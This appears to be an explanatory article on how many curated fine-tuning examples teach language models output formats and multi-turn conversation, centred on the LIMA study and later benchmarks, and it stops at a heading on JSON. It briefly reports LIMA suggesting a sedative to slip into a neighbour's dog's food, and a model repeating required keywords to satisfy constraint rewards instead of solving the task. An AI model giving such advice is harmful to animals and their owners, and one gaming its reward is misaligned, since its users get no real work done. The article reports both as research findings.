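# How many curated examples teach a language model output format and multi-turn conversation, compared with large noisy datasets

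## Fine-tuning on examples, and the two behaviours it is asked to teach

Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) further trains a language model to reproduce example responses to example prompts. Developers use it to turn a base model, trained only to predict text, into an assistant that answers people. Two of the behaviours they want to teach are following a required output format and holding a multi-turn conversation, where the model's answers to later messages fit the earlier ones. The number of examples each behaviour needs matters in practice because a small team can write and check a thousand examples by hand but not a million. Published experiments have used between six and about ten thousand examples. These counts are hard to compare without knowing what data each experiment trained on, which model it started from and how it scored the result.

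### From base model to assistant

A language model is first pretrained on an enormous body of text, which adjusts its parameters to predict each next token (a word or a piece of one). Pretraining doesn't teach the model to answer a user. *Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* (Lambert, 2025), a textbook on the training that follows, gives the example prompt "What is the capital of France?" A base model, which has only been pretrained, might continue with the same question about Germany and then Italy, because that extends the pattern. After supervised fine-tuning (SFT), the model replies that the capital is Paris.

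Preference tuning and reinforcement learning usually come next. In preference tuning, people or other models choose the better of two responses, and training moves the model towards the kind they chose. In reinforcement learning, the model generates its own answers and a scorer rewards the good ones. The two overlap because the scorer can be a reward model, which is a second network trained on human comparisons. The scorer can also be a program that checks a mathematical result. A post-trained model has gone through SFT and usually one of these later stages.

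SFT datasets have grown much larger. According to Lambert, OpenAI's InstructGPT recipe of 2022 used about 10,000 examples, and Tülu 3, an open recipe from 2024, used about a million, most of them machine-written. Some 2026 recipes train several specialist models and distil them into one, but they also start with general SFT.

Zhou, Liu and colleagues (2023), in *LIMA*, went the other way and fine-tuned a 65-billion-parameter base model on 1,000 examples. The idea they set out to test was the superficial alignment hypothesis. It holds that a model's knowledge and capabilities come almost entirely from pretraining, while alignment teaches the model which formats to use with users. If that is right, a rather small set of examples should be enough to tune a base model. (Lambert, for one, thinks the hypothesis wrong about post-training as a whole.)

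### The training loss

During SFT the model processes the whole text, prompt and response together, and assigns each token a probability given everything before it. The loss is the average negative log-probability of the response tokens:

$$\mathcal{L}(\theta) = -\frac{1}{|R|}\sum_{t \in R} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_{<t})$$

Here $x_t$ is the token at position $t$, $x_{<t}$ is everything before it, $\theta$ denotes the model's parameters, and $R$ is the set of positions that hold response tokens. The model still conditions every prediction on the prompt tokens, but they lie outside $R$ and so add no terms to the sum. Practitioners call this masking the prompt. *The Hitchhiker's Guide to Agentic AI* (Roitman, 2026) does it in one line of code, which overwrites the prompt tokens' labels with −100, a value that the loss function ignores.

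Suppose the response to the question about France has three tokens: "Paris", a full stop, and a token that marks the end of the turn. If the base model gives them probabilities of 0.5, 0.8 and 0.1, their negative natural logarithms are 0.693, 0.223 and 2.303, and the loss is the average, 1.073. More than two thirds of it comes from the last token, because the base model is unlikely to stop there. If training raises the probabilities to 0.6, 0.9 and 0.95, the loss falls to 0.222, and nearly nine tenths of the fall comes from the stopping token. In this example, the model could already produce the capital, and training mainly taught it to give the answer and then stop.

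Projects calculate the loss differently. *Recurrent Looped Transformer* (2026), an architecture paper, averages over the assistant's tokens within each example, as above. *JoyInside-VLM-Agent* (2026), on embodied agents, sums over them instead, so a long demonstration counts for more than a short one. It also gives tags and brackets no extra weight, so a closing bracket is one term among perhaps several hundred, even when the receiving program can't use the output without it.

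Masking the prompt is also only a convention. Shi (2025), in *Optimising Language Models for Downstream Tasks*, included the instructions in the loss and found that this helped most with small training sets and with long prompts paired with short answers. On LIMA's 1,000 examples, it gave a higher training loss on the responses but a lower loss on test data, which Shi interprets as less overfitting. Results from small training sets therefore depend partly on whether the loss includes the prompt.

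### A conversation as one sequence

A language model receives all speakers' messages as a single sequence of tokens, and a chat template is the rule for arranging them. In the common layout that Lambert describes, each message consists of a special opening marker, the name of the role, the text and a closing marker. The roles are system (standing instructions from the developer), user and assistant. To get an answer, the software adds the opening of an assistant message to the end of the sequence, and the model generates tokens until it produces the closing marker. Later messages are added to the same sequence.

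The training loss has to include the marker that ends an assistant message. Otherwise, the model isn't trained to stop and may run on into the user's next line. *Pearl-Chat* (2026), which describes a small model for Luganda, includes its end-of-text marker in the loss at this stage. In an exercise from Lambert, a one-billion-parameter base model is trained on No Robots, a set of about 10,000 human-written examples. At first, the model rambles, repeats the prompt and produces malformed role markers. After a few hundred training steps, it answers concisely and stops.

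Developers can train a model on every assistant turn in a conversation or only on the last. The *Mellum2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model family that uses both methods. The variant that answers directly trains on every assistant turn. The variant that reasons before answering trains only on the final turn, with the earlier turns as context, but each conversation is also cut into shorter versions that end at earlier turns, giving up to five samples in all. Thirty conversations could therefore give the first variant 30 training examples and the second as many as 150.

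### Three things called format

In its loosest sense, "format" means a general assistant style, in which the model answers the question in a helpful tone and at a sensible length. Zhou and colleagues wrote their own answers for LIMA in a uniform tone, and many of these begin by acknowledging the question.

A fixed format is a narrower requirement that the model always use one output layout for a task, such as a record with the same four fields for every customer complaint. The prompt need not mention the layout, because the model learns it from the examples.

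The model also has to follow stated constraints, which the user writes in the prompt and which change from prompt to prompt. *Instruction-Following Evaluation for Large Language Models* (Zhou, Lu and colleagues, 2023) lists 25 kinds that a program can check, including a word limit, an exact number of bullet points, an answer entirely in lower case and an answer without commas.

The number of examples needed for one of these can't be assumed to hold for another. A fixed format is the same every time, so each example shows everything the model has to learn. With stated constraints, the model must produce output that matches whatever the user wrote, including combinations absent from the training set. Some evidence suggests that this difference matters. In *What Makes Good Instruction-Tuning Data?* (2026), selected subsets improved results on knowledge and answer quality, but the full dataset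 still did better on stated constraints. The paper's explanation is that following such instructions depends more on coverage than on the quality of each example.

### The parts of multi-turn behaviour

The most basic part is taking turns, which means the model answers and then stops without writing the user's next message. Single-turn examples already teach much of this through the closing marker. The other parts require the model to use earlier messages.

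*MultiChallenge* (Sirdeshmukh, Deshpande and colleagues, 2025) uses conversations of up to ten turns to test whether a model can refer back, revise earlier work and keep following earlier instructions. In one, a user looking for a restaurant mentions their girlfriend's nut allergy, and later asks for dessert recipes without repeating it. In another, a user changes a schedule several times and then returns to the version before a particular change. In a third, a user planning a children's film festival rules out films with certain age ratings in the first message, and the model has to follow that rule to the end. The paper also tests self-coherence, which is whether the model stands by what it said earlier when a user wrongly contradicts it.

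In January 2025 the best model passed 41.4% of these tests. The figure is low partly because the team kept only conversations on which at least three of six leading models failed. Scores are higher on easier tests. *Hy-MultiTurn* (2026) notes that frontier models now score above 9 out of 10 on MT-Bench, a set of 80 two-turn questions. But it also cites Multi-IF, a 2024 test of whether models follow stated constraints, on which the best model's score fell from 87.7% to 70.7% over three turns.

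*TurnWise* (Graf, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2026) instead tests whether conversation makes a model worse at requests it can handle alone. It gave models the same request alone and at the end of a related conversation, and had another model choose the better response. A score below 50% means the answers got worse in conversation. GPT-5.2 scored 47.6% and the open model Olmo 3 7B scored 38.9%. Each request made sense without the earlier messages, so the test measures how well a model handles a long context more than whether it can use what was said earlier.

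### Reading an example count

Here, a curated set is a small training set whose examples were written, edited or chosen one by one, or passed strict filters for quality and variety. A noisy pool is a large collection of mixed quality, with errors, duplicates or inconsistent style. Comparing a thousand curated examples with fifty thousand noisy ones changes both size and quality, so the result doesn't show which one mattered. A random baseline, which is a set of the same size as the selected one drawn at random from the same pool, helps by keeping size constant.

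The starting model matters at least as much. LIMA started from a base model, which had not yet been trained to act as an assistant. Graf and colleagues used their 10,000 conversations to further train a version of Olmo 3 that had already gone through SFT. Their count is larger, but it is the number of examples used to improve an existing assistant in one respect, so the difference between the two counts is not meaningful.

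The number of examples needed also depends on the acceptable failure rate. A person reading answers can tolerate a broken layout in one of twenty, but that rate is probably too high for a program that parses thousands of answers a day. Errors also accumulate over a conversation. If each turn fails independently 5% of the time, only about 60% of ten-turn conversations are free of failures, compared with about 90% at a failure rate of 1%. Small tests cannot reliably distinguish these rates. A model that passes all 50 test prompts may still have a true failure rate of almost 6%, at the 95% confidence level. A claim that a hundred examples were enough may therefore mean only that no failures appeared in a short test.

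### How the experiments score responses

The most common measure is the win rate, the share of paired comparisons in which a judge, either a person or a model, prefers one model's response to another's. For LIMA, annotators saw one prompt with two responses and could also call a tie if neither was significantly better, so it matters whether a quoted percentage includes ties. Zhou and colleagues also measured agreement between judges, giving one point for the same verdict, half a point if only one judge called a tie, and no points otherwise. Agreement was 82% between pairs of crowd workers and 78% between GPT-4 and crowd workers.

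That was for single prompts, and model judges can do much worse on long conversations. Sirdeshmukh and colleagues found only 36% agreement between experienced human raters and a judge given the raw conversation. Agreement rose to 93% once people had written a yes-or-no question for each test, such as whether any of the suggested desserts contains nuts.

For its smaller comparisons, the LIMA team had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade the helpfulness of responses from 1 to 6. A 3 already means a clear and complete answer that may lack detail, and the definition of a 6 mentions headings, bullet points or numbered lists. A training set full of tidy lists could therefore raise the grade without making the answers more correct. For other tests, the team read the responses themselves and labelled each one Fail, Pass or Excellent.

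IFEval, the benchmark that Zhou, Lu and colleagues built from their 25 kinds of constraint, uses a program instead of judges to check responses to its 541 prompts. A response that meets two of the three constraints in its prompt counts as a failure at the prompt level and as two successes out of three at the instruction level. For the strict score, the program checks the response as written. For the loose score, it also counts a response as passing if it passes without its bold or italic marks, first line or last line, so an opening line like "Sure, here it is" doesn't cause a failure.

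*DIAL* (2026) reports that five recent open models scored between 61.7% and 83.4% on IFEval at the strict prompt level. They scored about 10% when the prompt left out the constraints, which is roughly what a model gets by chance. IFEval does not measure the quality of the answer, and developers can train on the same 25 kinds of constraint. *DIAL* therefore also reports results on IFBench, whose kinds of constraint do not appear in its training data.

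AlpacaEval is the standard automatic win rate for single-turn chat. A strong model compares each response with one from a fixed reference model. Model judges tend to favour longer answers, so *Length-Controlled AlpacaEval* (2024) estimates what the win rate would be if the responses were as long as the reference model's. According to *RainbowPO* (2024), this correction raised the rank correlation with Chatbot Arena, a site where people vote between anonymous models, from 0.93 to 0.98.

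*Anchored Preference Optimization and Contrastive Revisions* (2024) points out that the correction can go wrong for a model whose responses are nearly all long or nearly all short, and AlpacaEval does not check for this. In *Following Length Constraints in Instructions* (2024), changing only the requested length moved one model's corrected win rate from 23% to 29%. When two training sets differ in response length, a gap of a few points between the resulting models may be partly due to length.

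## How a set of one thousand examples was built and trained on

Much of the interest in small training sets goes back to LIMA ("Less Is More for Alignment"). Zhou and colleagues, from Meta AI and three universities, built its set of one thousand examples in 2023, when other teams were training on datasets of up to several million instructions. They wanted varied prompts, but responses that all shared the style of a helpful assistant. This fits the superficial alignment hypothesis, which holds that fine-tuning mainly teaches a model how to present what it already knows. If so, the responses should all use the same style, and varied prompts should help the model apply that style to new requests.

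### Where the examples came from

The 1,000 examples contain about 750,000 tokens and come from five sources:

| Source | Examples | Average prompt (tokens) | Average response (tokens) | Share of response tokens |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stack Exchange | 400 | 118 | 527 | 31% |
| wikiHow | 200 | 12 | 1,811 | 53% |
| Reddit stories | 150 | 34 | 274 | 6% |
| Natural Instructions | 50 | 236 | 92 | 1% |
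| Written by the team | 200 | 40 | 334 | 10% |

Stack Exchange is a network of 179 question-and-answer sites where users vote on each other's posts. The team dropped five niche sites, then took 200 examples from the 75 sites on science and technology and 200 from the other 99, on subjects such as cooking and travel. They sampled with a temperature of 3 to keep the biggest sites from dominating. Under the usual formula, this raises each site's share to the power of one third, so a site with 1,000 times as many questions as another has only 10 times the chance of selection.

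Within each site, the team took the highest-scoring questions whose titles made sense alone, and kept the top answer if its score was at least 10. A program then discarded answers shorter than 1,200 characters or longer than 4,096, answers in the first person, and answers that referred to other answers. Phrases like "as mentioned" make little sense from an assistant with no earlier answer to refer to. The program also removed links, images and most HTML formatting, but kept code blocks and lists.

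For each wikiHow example, the team picked one of 19 categories at random and then a how-to article within it. They used the title as the prompt and the body as the response. If the article began with "This article...", they changed that to "The following answer...".

Reddit needed more manual work, because its most popular replies are often jokes. The team chose 150 examples by hand from r/WritingPrompts, a forum where one user posts a premise and others write the story. They also selected 50 text-generation tasks, such as summarising and paraphrasing, from Super-Natural Instructions, a research collection of language tasks, and drew one random example from each. They lightly edited some of these examples to match the style of their own answers.

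The researchers wrote both the prompts and the answers for the remaining 200 examples. They split into Group A and Group B, and each group wrote 250 prompts based on their own interests or their friends'. Group A's prompts were used for the 200 training examples and a development set of 50, while 230 of Group B's went into the final test. In early trials, answers that began by acknowledging the question generally improved the model. The team guesses that this helps the model reason before it commits to an answer. Thirteen of the training prompts are toxic or malicious, and their responses refuse at least part of the request and explain why. The thousand examples also include six with formatting requirements, which the team added after the model had trouble with such requests.

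The 1,000 examples were curated with varying degrees of care. The team wrote only 200 of them, while 600 were automatically sampled and filtered from sites where users had already done much of the quality control. Copying the method in a field without such a site would probably require writing far more examples by hand.

Articles from wikiHow make up a fifth of the examples but more than half of the response tokens. If the training code averages the loss over all the tokens in a batch, the articles count more than five times as much as the team's own answers. If it averages the loss within each example first, the two sources count equally.

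GAIR's *Dataset for LIMA*, the public copy of the data, has 1,030 training examples, which matches the original 1,000 plus 30 dialogues that the team wrote or edited for a separate experiment on conversation.

### Training, and why the team set perplexity aside

The team started from LLaMA 65B, a base model from Meta, and trained it for 15 epochs, or passes through the 1,000 examples. The learning rate, which sets the size of each update, fell steadily from 0.00001 to 0.000001. With 32 examples in each batch, one epoch took about 31 updates and the full run about 470. The team also used dropout, a common method for reducing overfitting that randomly switches off part of the network's signal. The dropout rate increased from zero at the bottom layer to 0.3 at the top.

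Zhou and colleagues added a new token to mark the end of each turn. LLaMA already had a token for the end of a text, but the model could have learned other associations for it during pretraining. The team also truncated any text longer than 2,048 tokens. The wikiHow responses averaged 1,811 tokens, so some of them probably lost their endings, including the end-of-turn token.

The most surprising finding from the training run concerns perplexity, which is the exponential of the average loss:

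$$\text{PPL} = e^{\mathcal{L}}$$

In the earlier example about the capital of France, the base model's loss of 1.073 corresponds to a perplexity of about 2.9. On average, the model was about as uncertain as if it were choosing among three equally likely tokens. Developers often measure perplexity on examples kept out of training. When it starts to rise, they usually conclude that the model is overfitting and stop training.

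During LIMA's training, perplexity on 2,000 held-out Stack Exchange answers rose, but the model's responses improved, as graded by GPT-3.5 Turbo. Zhou and colleagues saw similar trends in models with 7 and 30 billion parameters and with other mixtures of data. They therefore used the 50 development prompts to choose a checkpoint (a saved version of the model) by hand from between the fifth and tenth epochs.

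One possible explanation is that perplexity measures how well the model predicts one particular person's answer. Most questions have many good answers, and a model that has developed a consistent style will assign lower probabilities to answers worded differently. Its perplexity can then rise even if its answers improve.

The finding has held up on much newer models. *A Few Teacher Steps Go a Long Way* (2026) describes training models to answer questions by searching Wikipedia. In 10 of 11 runs on full demonstrations, the held-out loss was lowest after the first epoch, but the success rate always peaked in the third epoch or later. Choosing the checkpoint with the lowest loss would have lowered the success rate by 2.1 to 6.7 percentage points.

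It is less clear whether picking a checkpoint by hand helped. Chang, Zhang and Wu (2026), in *From Checkpoint Variation to Selection Gains in Supervised Fine-Tuning*, studied 60 training runs on mathematics. Choosing a checkpoint by the accuracy of its generated answers beat choosing by held-out loss by 0.71 points, but it beat keeping the last checkpoint by only 0.01 points, with a 95% interval from −0.33 to 0.35. Increasing the number of validation examples from 32 to about 310 improved the choice by only 0.32 points. Mathematical answers are easier to score than LIMA's open-ended ones, so a selection based on 50 prompts and the team's own judgement could well have been noisier. The team was probably right to ignore perplexity, but there is little reason to think their chosen checkpoint was much better than its neighbours.

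The model sees all 1,000 examples in each epoch, so by the end of the tenth it has processed 10,000, counting repeats. Kopiczko, Vaze and colleagues (2026), in *Data Repetition Beats Data Scaling in Long-CoT Supervised Fine-Tuning*, kept the number of updates fixed at 51,200 and varied the number of different examples. A 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model trained on 1,600 examples 32 times averaged 39% on hard mathematics and science questions, compared with 17% for the same model after a single pass through 51,200 examples. Here too, held-out loss rose while accuracy improved.

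Much of that gap came from the models learning to end their answers. After one epoch they finished 24% of their answers within the length limit, compared with about 89% after 32 epochs. The training examples were reasoning traces that can run to thousands of tokens, so the effect may be smaller for LIMA's shorter answers. Still, if an experiment makes one pass over a large dataset and many passes over a small one, the two runs differ in repetition as well as in the dataset used.

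### LIMA against the models of April 2023

The main test used 300 prompts, 230 from Group B and 70 from r/AskReddit. For each prompt, the team generated one response from LIMA and one from each of five other models, and asked crowd workers to judge which was better, LIMA's response or the other model's. The team then gave GPT-4 the same instructions.

The team compared LIMA with five other models. They reproduced one, Alpaca 65B, by training LIMA's base model, LLaMA 65B, on the 52,000 machine-written examples in the Alpaca dataset. The others were OpenAI's DaVinci003, which had been trained with reinforcement learning from human feedback, and the April 2023 versions of Bard, Claude and GPT-4. The table shows LIMA's wins, ties and losses as percentages.

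| Opponent | Crowd workers (win / tie / loss) | GPT-4 as judge (win / tie / loss) |
|---|---|---|
| Alpaca 65B | 53 / 21 / 26 | 64 / 19 / 17 |
| DaVinci003 | 44 / 21 / 35 | 54 / 23 / 23 |
| Bard | 33 / 25 / 42 | 27 / 26 / 47 |
| Claude | 24 / 22 / 54 | 14 / 23 / 63 |
| GPT-4 | 18 / 25 / 57 | 19 / 15 / 66 |

The paper's abstract reports that LIMA's responses were "either equivalent or strictly preferred to GPT-4 in 43% of cases". That figure combines 18% wins and 25% ties. *MetaAI*, a forum post from 2023, objects that combining them makes the result sound better than it is. With ties excluded, LIMA won 24% of its comparisons with GPT-4 and 67% of those with Alpaca.

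Some of the gaps between wins and losses are also too small to interpret. If each prompt counts as one independent judgement, each gap has a 95% margin of error of about ten points. The crowd workers' 27-point preference for LIMA over Alpaca is well outside that margin, but LIMA's nine-point lead over DaVinci003 and its nine-point deficit against Bard are within it.

The comparison with Alpaca is the most useful for judging how many examples a model needs, because the two models share a base model and differ in their fine-tuning data. The result suggests that 1,000 good examples can beat 52,000 worse ones, but the two sets differ in quality and style as well as size. LIMA's training responses are also much longer than Alpaca's, which could have swayed the judges. The team didn't train on 1,000 random Alpaca examples or on 52,000 examples of LIMA's quality.

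The researchers also graded LIMA's responses to 50 of the test prompts without comparing them to other models' responses. They labelled 50% Excellent, 38% Pass and 12% Fail, so 88% met the requirements of the prompt. With only 50 prompts, the true failure rate could be from about 5% to 24%. Zhou and colleagues acknowledge that LIMA is less robust than a product, since an unlucky sample or an adversarial prompt can often produce a weak response.

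Of those 50 prompts, 43 resembled a training example in format, such as a request for advice or a letter. The team added 13 more unfamiliar prompts to the other seven. Of the 20 responses, 45% were excellent and 20% failed. This is encouraging, but 20 responses are too few to rule out a real drop in quality on unfamiliar requests.

LIMA did worse on safety, responding safely to 80% of 30 sensitive prompts but to only 6 of the 10 with malicious intent. When one user wanted to slip something into a neighbour's dog's food to stop it barking, LIMA suggested a sedating drug. *MetaAI* points out that the team didn't give these prompts to the other models, so the 80% can't be compared with anything. Thirteen training examples taught LIMA to refuse some requests, though apparently not reliably.

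The same post criticises the team for running no standard benchmarks. Commenters disagreed, and I think they were partly right. One argued that alignment training is unlikely to improve the capabilities that general-knowledge tests measure, and another that human evaluation is usually better than most benchmarks. A test of factual accuracy would still have been useful, since a crowd worker can easily prefer a fluent answer that is wrong.

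### Quality, diversity and quantity

The team also ran three ablations, experiments in which they tried to change one ingredient at a time. They used the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA, generated five responses to each test prompt, and had GPT-3.5 Turbo grade each response from 1 to 6.

The quality experiment compared training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 unfiltered ones from the same site. The model trained on the filtered set scored 3.83, and the one trained on the unfiltered set scored 3.33. This is the cleanest of the three experiments because the unfiltered set serves as a random baseline.

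Some of the half-point gain may be unrelated to factual accuracy. The filters removed every answer under 1,200 characters, so they selected for length as well as quality, and the grader's scale gives higher scores for detail and tidy layout.

Later studies of model judges make this a serious concern. In *Style Outweighs Substance*, Feuer, Goldblum and colleagues (2024) used four judges, including a version of GPT-3.5 Turbo, to score responses on several criteria and overall. The style scores had a correlation of 0.999 with the overall scores, compared with 0.881 for correctness. The researchers also altered one model's responses and had a judge rescore them. Changing an important fact in every response lowered the model's score by 13%, while making the responses more concise lowered it by 63%.

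Newer judge models still favor formatted text. In *Judging the Judges* (2026), four of five models strongly favored text with markdown headings, bold type and bullet points over plain prose with the same content. On a sample of 30 pairs, those four chose the formatted version 73% to 97% of the time, while two human annotators chose it 57% of the time on average.

The diversity ablation compared training on 2,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples with training on 2,000 wikiHow examples. Both sources have good responses, but wikiHow's prompts are all "how to" questions. The model trained on Stack Exchange scored 3.83, and the one trained on wikiHow scored 3.49. Zhou and colleagues interpret this as a benefit of varied prompts, but acknowledge that the two sources may differ in other ways. Example lengths do differ in the main training set, where wikiHow's prompts are about a tenth as long as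 Stack Exchange's and its responses are more than three times as long.

Even so, a grader's preference for long answers and lists can't easily explain this result. Articles on wikiHow are long and full of numbered steps, so a grader with only that preference should have favored the model trained on them. That model may have turned too many of its answers into how-to guides. A better test would vary the range of prompts within one source and hold response length constant.

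To test the effect of quantity, the team trained on sets of 2,000, 4,000, 8,000, 16,000 and 32,000 filtered Stack Exchange examples. The grades stayed roughly flat despite the 16-fold increase. Zhou and colleagues conclude that more data doesn't necessarily help unless the prompts also become more diverse.

The smallest training set in this experiment has 2,000 examples, although the experiment is often cited as evidence that 1,000 are enough. In a footnote, the team explains that the 7-billion-parameter model could learn from 1,000 examples but that training was more stable with at least 2,000. The curve therefore doesn't show what happens between 1,000 and 2,000 examples. The team also didn't repeat the experiment at LIMA's own size, 65 billion parameters.

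The larger sets may also have been slightly lower in quality, because the team took the highest-scoring questions on each site first and had to go further down the list to collect 32,000 examples. If so, a small benefit from quantity could have offset the loss in quality.

The grader could also have hidden an improvement. A model may pick up the style of Stack Exchange answers within 2,000 examples and keep improving in ways that barely change the scores GPT-3.5 Turbo gives. A study by Feuer and colleagues gives some reason to suspect this. It compared publicly available post-trained models on 19 benchmarks with known correct answers, covering knowledge, instruction following and safety. The amount of SFT data and the diversity of its prompts were the most important predictors of better results. This agrees with LIMA's finding on diversity but not its finding on quantity.

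The test prompts favoured LIMA somewhat. Group B was supposed to write them independently of Group A, but Zhou and colleagues report that the groups had significant contact beforehand and that some shared assumptions are visible in the data. This matters most for the comparisons with other companies' models, which had no training examples from Group A, and less for the ablations, because none of their training sets contained the team's own prompts.

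### How the comparison has dated

The commercial models in the test are now outdated. The paper described GPT-4 as the state of the art in May 2023, but OpenAI and its competitors have since released far stronger models. LIMA's 58% of wins and ties against Bard measures how close a small project could get to a commercial product that spring, not how close 1,000 examples would bring a new base model to a current assistant.

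Alpaca is also a dated comparison. Its 52,000 examples were an early attempt at machine-written training data, and they were easier to beat than a large dataset made with more care would have been. Kopiczko and colleagues note that Olmo 3's developers trained on more than two million SFT examples for two epochs. LIMA was not compared with a model trained from the same base on a large, carefully filtered dataset, so its results leave open whether a small curated set could match one.

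## How many examples it takes to teach an output format

LIMA's thousand examples include six that Zhou and colleagues added to teach the model to follow a requested structure. Without them, the model answered many questions well but was unreliable when a prompt asked for a specific structure, such as a summary in bullet points or an article with several required elements. One example was a product page with sections called Highlights, About the Product and How to Use. Another was a set of question-and-answer pairs based on an article.

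The team compared the model trained on all 1,000 examples with one trained on the other 994. One test prompt asked for a coffee shop's marketing plan with five named parts, although the training data contained no marketing plans. Without the six examples, the model wrote an executive summary for an invented café and listed what the plan would include, but didn't use the requested headings. With them, it used all five headings in order and filled in each one, including a monthly budget for email and advertising. Another prompt asked for a news story about jobs in bullet-point form. The model continued the story in prose without the six examples and gave the bullet points with them.

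The published evidence consists of these two pairs of outputs, which the team selected. The team writes that responses to "a few questions" improved greatly, but gives no success rate for either model. The comparison's strength is that the two training sets differ only by the six examples.

The team added the six examples to a much larger set and didn't train a model on the six alone. The 200 wikiHow articles had probably already taught the model to write under headings, so the six examples may only have taught it to take the headings from the prompt.

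### A layout that never changes

A fixed format is easier to study, because every response either has the layout or doesn't. In *Revisiting the Superficial Alignment Hypothesis*, Raghavendra, Nath and Hendryx (2024) counted format errors in Llama 3 base models with 8 and 70 billion parameters after fine-tuning them on 100 examples, 1,000 examples or a full training set. The two tasks were school mathematics (7,500 examples in the full set) and questions that require combining two facts (2,700).

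For mathematics, each response had to split the problem into sub-questions, answer them one by one, and put the final number after a delimiter of four hash signs. In one training example, Natalia sells clips to 48 friends in April and half as many in May, and the user asks for the total. Slightly shortened, the response is:

```
How many clips in May? ** 48/2 = 24
How many altogether? ** 48 + 24 = 72
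#### 72
```

The layout lets a program find the answer by searching for the hash signs. If the model leaves them out, the program may miss a correct answer.

The team had GPT-4o check every incorrect response separately for format errors, reasoning errors and, in mathematics, arithmetic errors. A response could have all three. Format errors dropped with the first 100 examples and changed little after that. Reasoning errors kept falling up to the full training set, and task accuracy rose roughly as a power law.

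Training on a hundred examples takes few updates. The 8-billion-parameter model trained on them three times in batches of two, for 150 updates. The 70-billion-parameter model used batches of 16, so it learned the layout in about 20 updates.

The error counts could miss correct answers in the wrong layout, because GPT-4o checked only wrong answers. This is most likely for the two-fact questions, where the grading instructions allowed a correct direct answer even though the training format required intermediate steps. That task also had only 100 test questions.

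Raghavendra and colleagues also report that in mathematics, total mistakes correlated more closely with reasoning errors (r² = 0.98) than with format errors (r² = 0.93). Each value seems to come from just four versions of the model, so I wouldn't read much into the difference. The error counts are better evidence that the model learns the format early.

The experiment had no training sizes between zero and 100, so saturation could have come much sooner. *A Llama walks into the 'Bar'* (2025), on fine-tuning for the American bar exam, covers some of that range. It reports how often a program failed to parse the model's response:

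| Training examples | Llama 2 | Llama 3 |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 42.72% | 30.47% |
| 1 | 30.98% | 12.50% |
| 20 | below 5% | below 5% |

A single example removed more than half of Llama 3's failures, and 20 examples removed most of the failures in both models. But lowering the failure rate from just below 5% to 0.1% could take far more than another 20 examples.

A format learned from few examples can also depend on the prompt. *Chinese Essay Rhetoric Recognition Using LoRA, In-context Learning and Model Ensemble* (2026) describes a 72-billion-parameter version of Qwen 2.5, fine-tuned on 50 examples to label figures of speech in JSON, a text format for records with named fields. Adding worked examples to the prompt when using the fine-tuned model made JSON errors much more common than with the plain prompt, which was closer to the training data.

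With the plain prompt, the model more often invented categories that weren't on the list of allowed labels. A parser would accept those responses, but a program expecting a listed label would reject them, so format tests should check the allowed values as well as the brackets.

The output limit should also leave enough room for the full answer. If the model reaches the limit halfway through a record, the missing bracket looks like a failure to learn the format. *Parsed, Plausible, Wrong* (2026), which compares output formats for small models, avoids this by setting each format's limit at 1.25 times the length of its longest correct output.

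### Constraints that change with the prompt

A model needs more examples to follow constraints stated in the prompt than to learn a fixed layout, because it can't learn one layout and repeat it. Raghavendra and colleagues trained Llama 3 8B on up to 5,000 examples from Conifer, a dataset whose prompts contain many explicit requirements, and tested it on IFEval. Their fitted curve gives a score of about 46 at 100 examples and 64 at 5,000. The curve shows no sign of the early saturation they found for a fixed layout, although they note that instruction-following scores were less regular than mathematics scores.

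They also tried Dolly, a set of 15,000 ordinary instructions with few such requirements. The fitted curve for Dolly reaches only about 49 with all 15,000 examples, so a smaller set that contains the right kind of request can beat one three times its size. The result reflects relevance as much as quality, since even a good answer to "How do I start running?" doesn't teach a model to follow word limits.

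A high IFEval score may reflect practice on the benchmark's 25 kinds of constraint. *Generalizing Verifiable Instruction Following* (Pyatkin, Malik and colleagues, 2025) introduced IFBench, which tests whether the skill carries over to 58 other kinds, such as using twice as many statements as questions, starting each word with the next letter of the alphabet, or producing a table with exactly seven rows. The team added most of these constraints to real user requests that had been held back from the source dataset's release, and people checked that each request and constraint made sense together. A program checks the responses to the benchmark's 300 prompts.

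The team's results for Tülu 3, an open model with 8 billion parameters, show how much lower the scores are on the new constraints:

| Stage of training | IFEval | IFBench |
|---|---|---|
| SFT | 72.8 | 20.7 |
| SFT and preference tuning | 81.1 | 25.5 |
| The same, then reinforcement learning on constraints | 92.2 | 44.6 |

Tülu 3's SFT stage used about a million examples, and the resulting model still failed almost four fifths of IFBench. Pyatkin and colleagues conclude that most models overfit to IFEval's constraints. Overfitting probably explains some of the failures, but they also deliberately chose difficult constraints, such as writing a story in palindromes, which a model could fail even if it hadn't overfitted.

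Their training experiments are better evidence on transfer. They trained models on 29 new kinds of constraint they had written, which appear in neither benchmark, plus 5 to 25 of the kinds in IFEval. Adding more of the IFEval kinds raised the IFEval score but had much less effect on the IFBench score.

Another experiment changed only the numbers inside the constraints. For example, the model was trained on limits of 20 to 40 sentences and then tested on limits of 1 to 20. It consistently did worse than a model trained on the test range, even though the rule was the same. Training on a wider range that included the test values worked about as well as training on the test range, and often better.

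Some skills did transfer. When the team removed all constraints on upper and lower case from training, or all constraints on visible formatting, the IFEval score barely changed. Removing the constraints on length or keywords lowered it the most. This fits the idea that the model needs practice with counting and placing words, but can already write in capitals or add a title if asked.

These experiments used reinforcement learning, mostly with 60,000 to 100,000 prompts, so they don't show how many examples SFT needs. For one comparison with fixed training examples, the team built 31,751 pairs of responses, each with one that met every constraint and one that didn't. They used these pairs for further preference tuning on a version of Tülu 3 that had already had some, and it scored 79.7 on IFEval and 29.3 on IFBench. Reinforcement learning on the same prompts gave 89.7 and 30.6, a large advantage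 on the familiar constraints in IFEval and a small one on the new constraints in IFBench.

Training on constraints also lowered Tülu 3's win rate on AlpacaEval, from 33.5% to 21.3% after the main reinforcement learning run. In one response, the model repeated the required keywords over and over instead of solving a pricing problem for a flower shop. Adding a reward for general answer quality brought the win rate back to 31.6%, but the model then scored only 30 on IFBench.

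In mid-2025, Claude 4 Sonnet and Qwen3-32B scored below 50% on IFBench, but Artificial Analysis' *IFBench Benchmark* now lists newer models such as Grok 4.3 at 83.3% and MiniMax-M3 at 82.9%. Pyatkin and colleagues published their constraints, so some of the gain may come from training on similar ones. Either way, the low scores of 2025 did not reflect a lasting limit on what models can learn.

### JSON and constrained decoding

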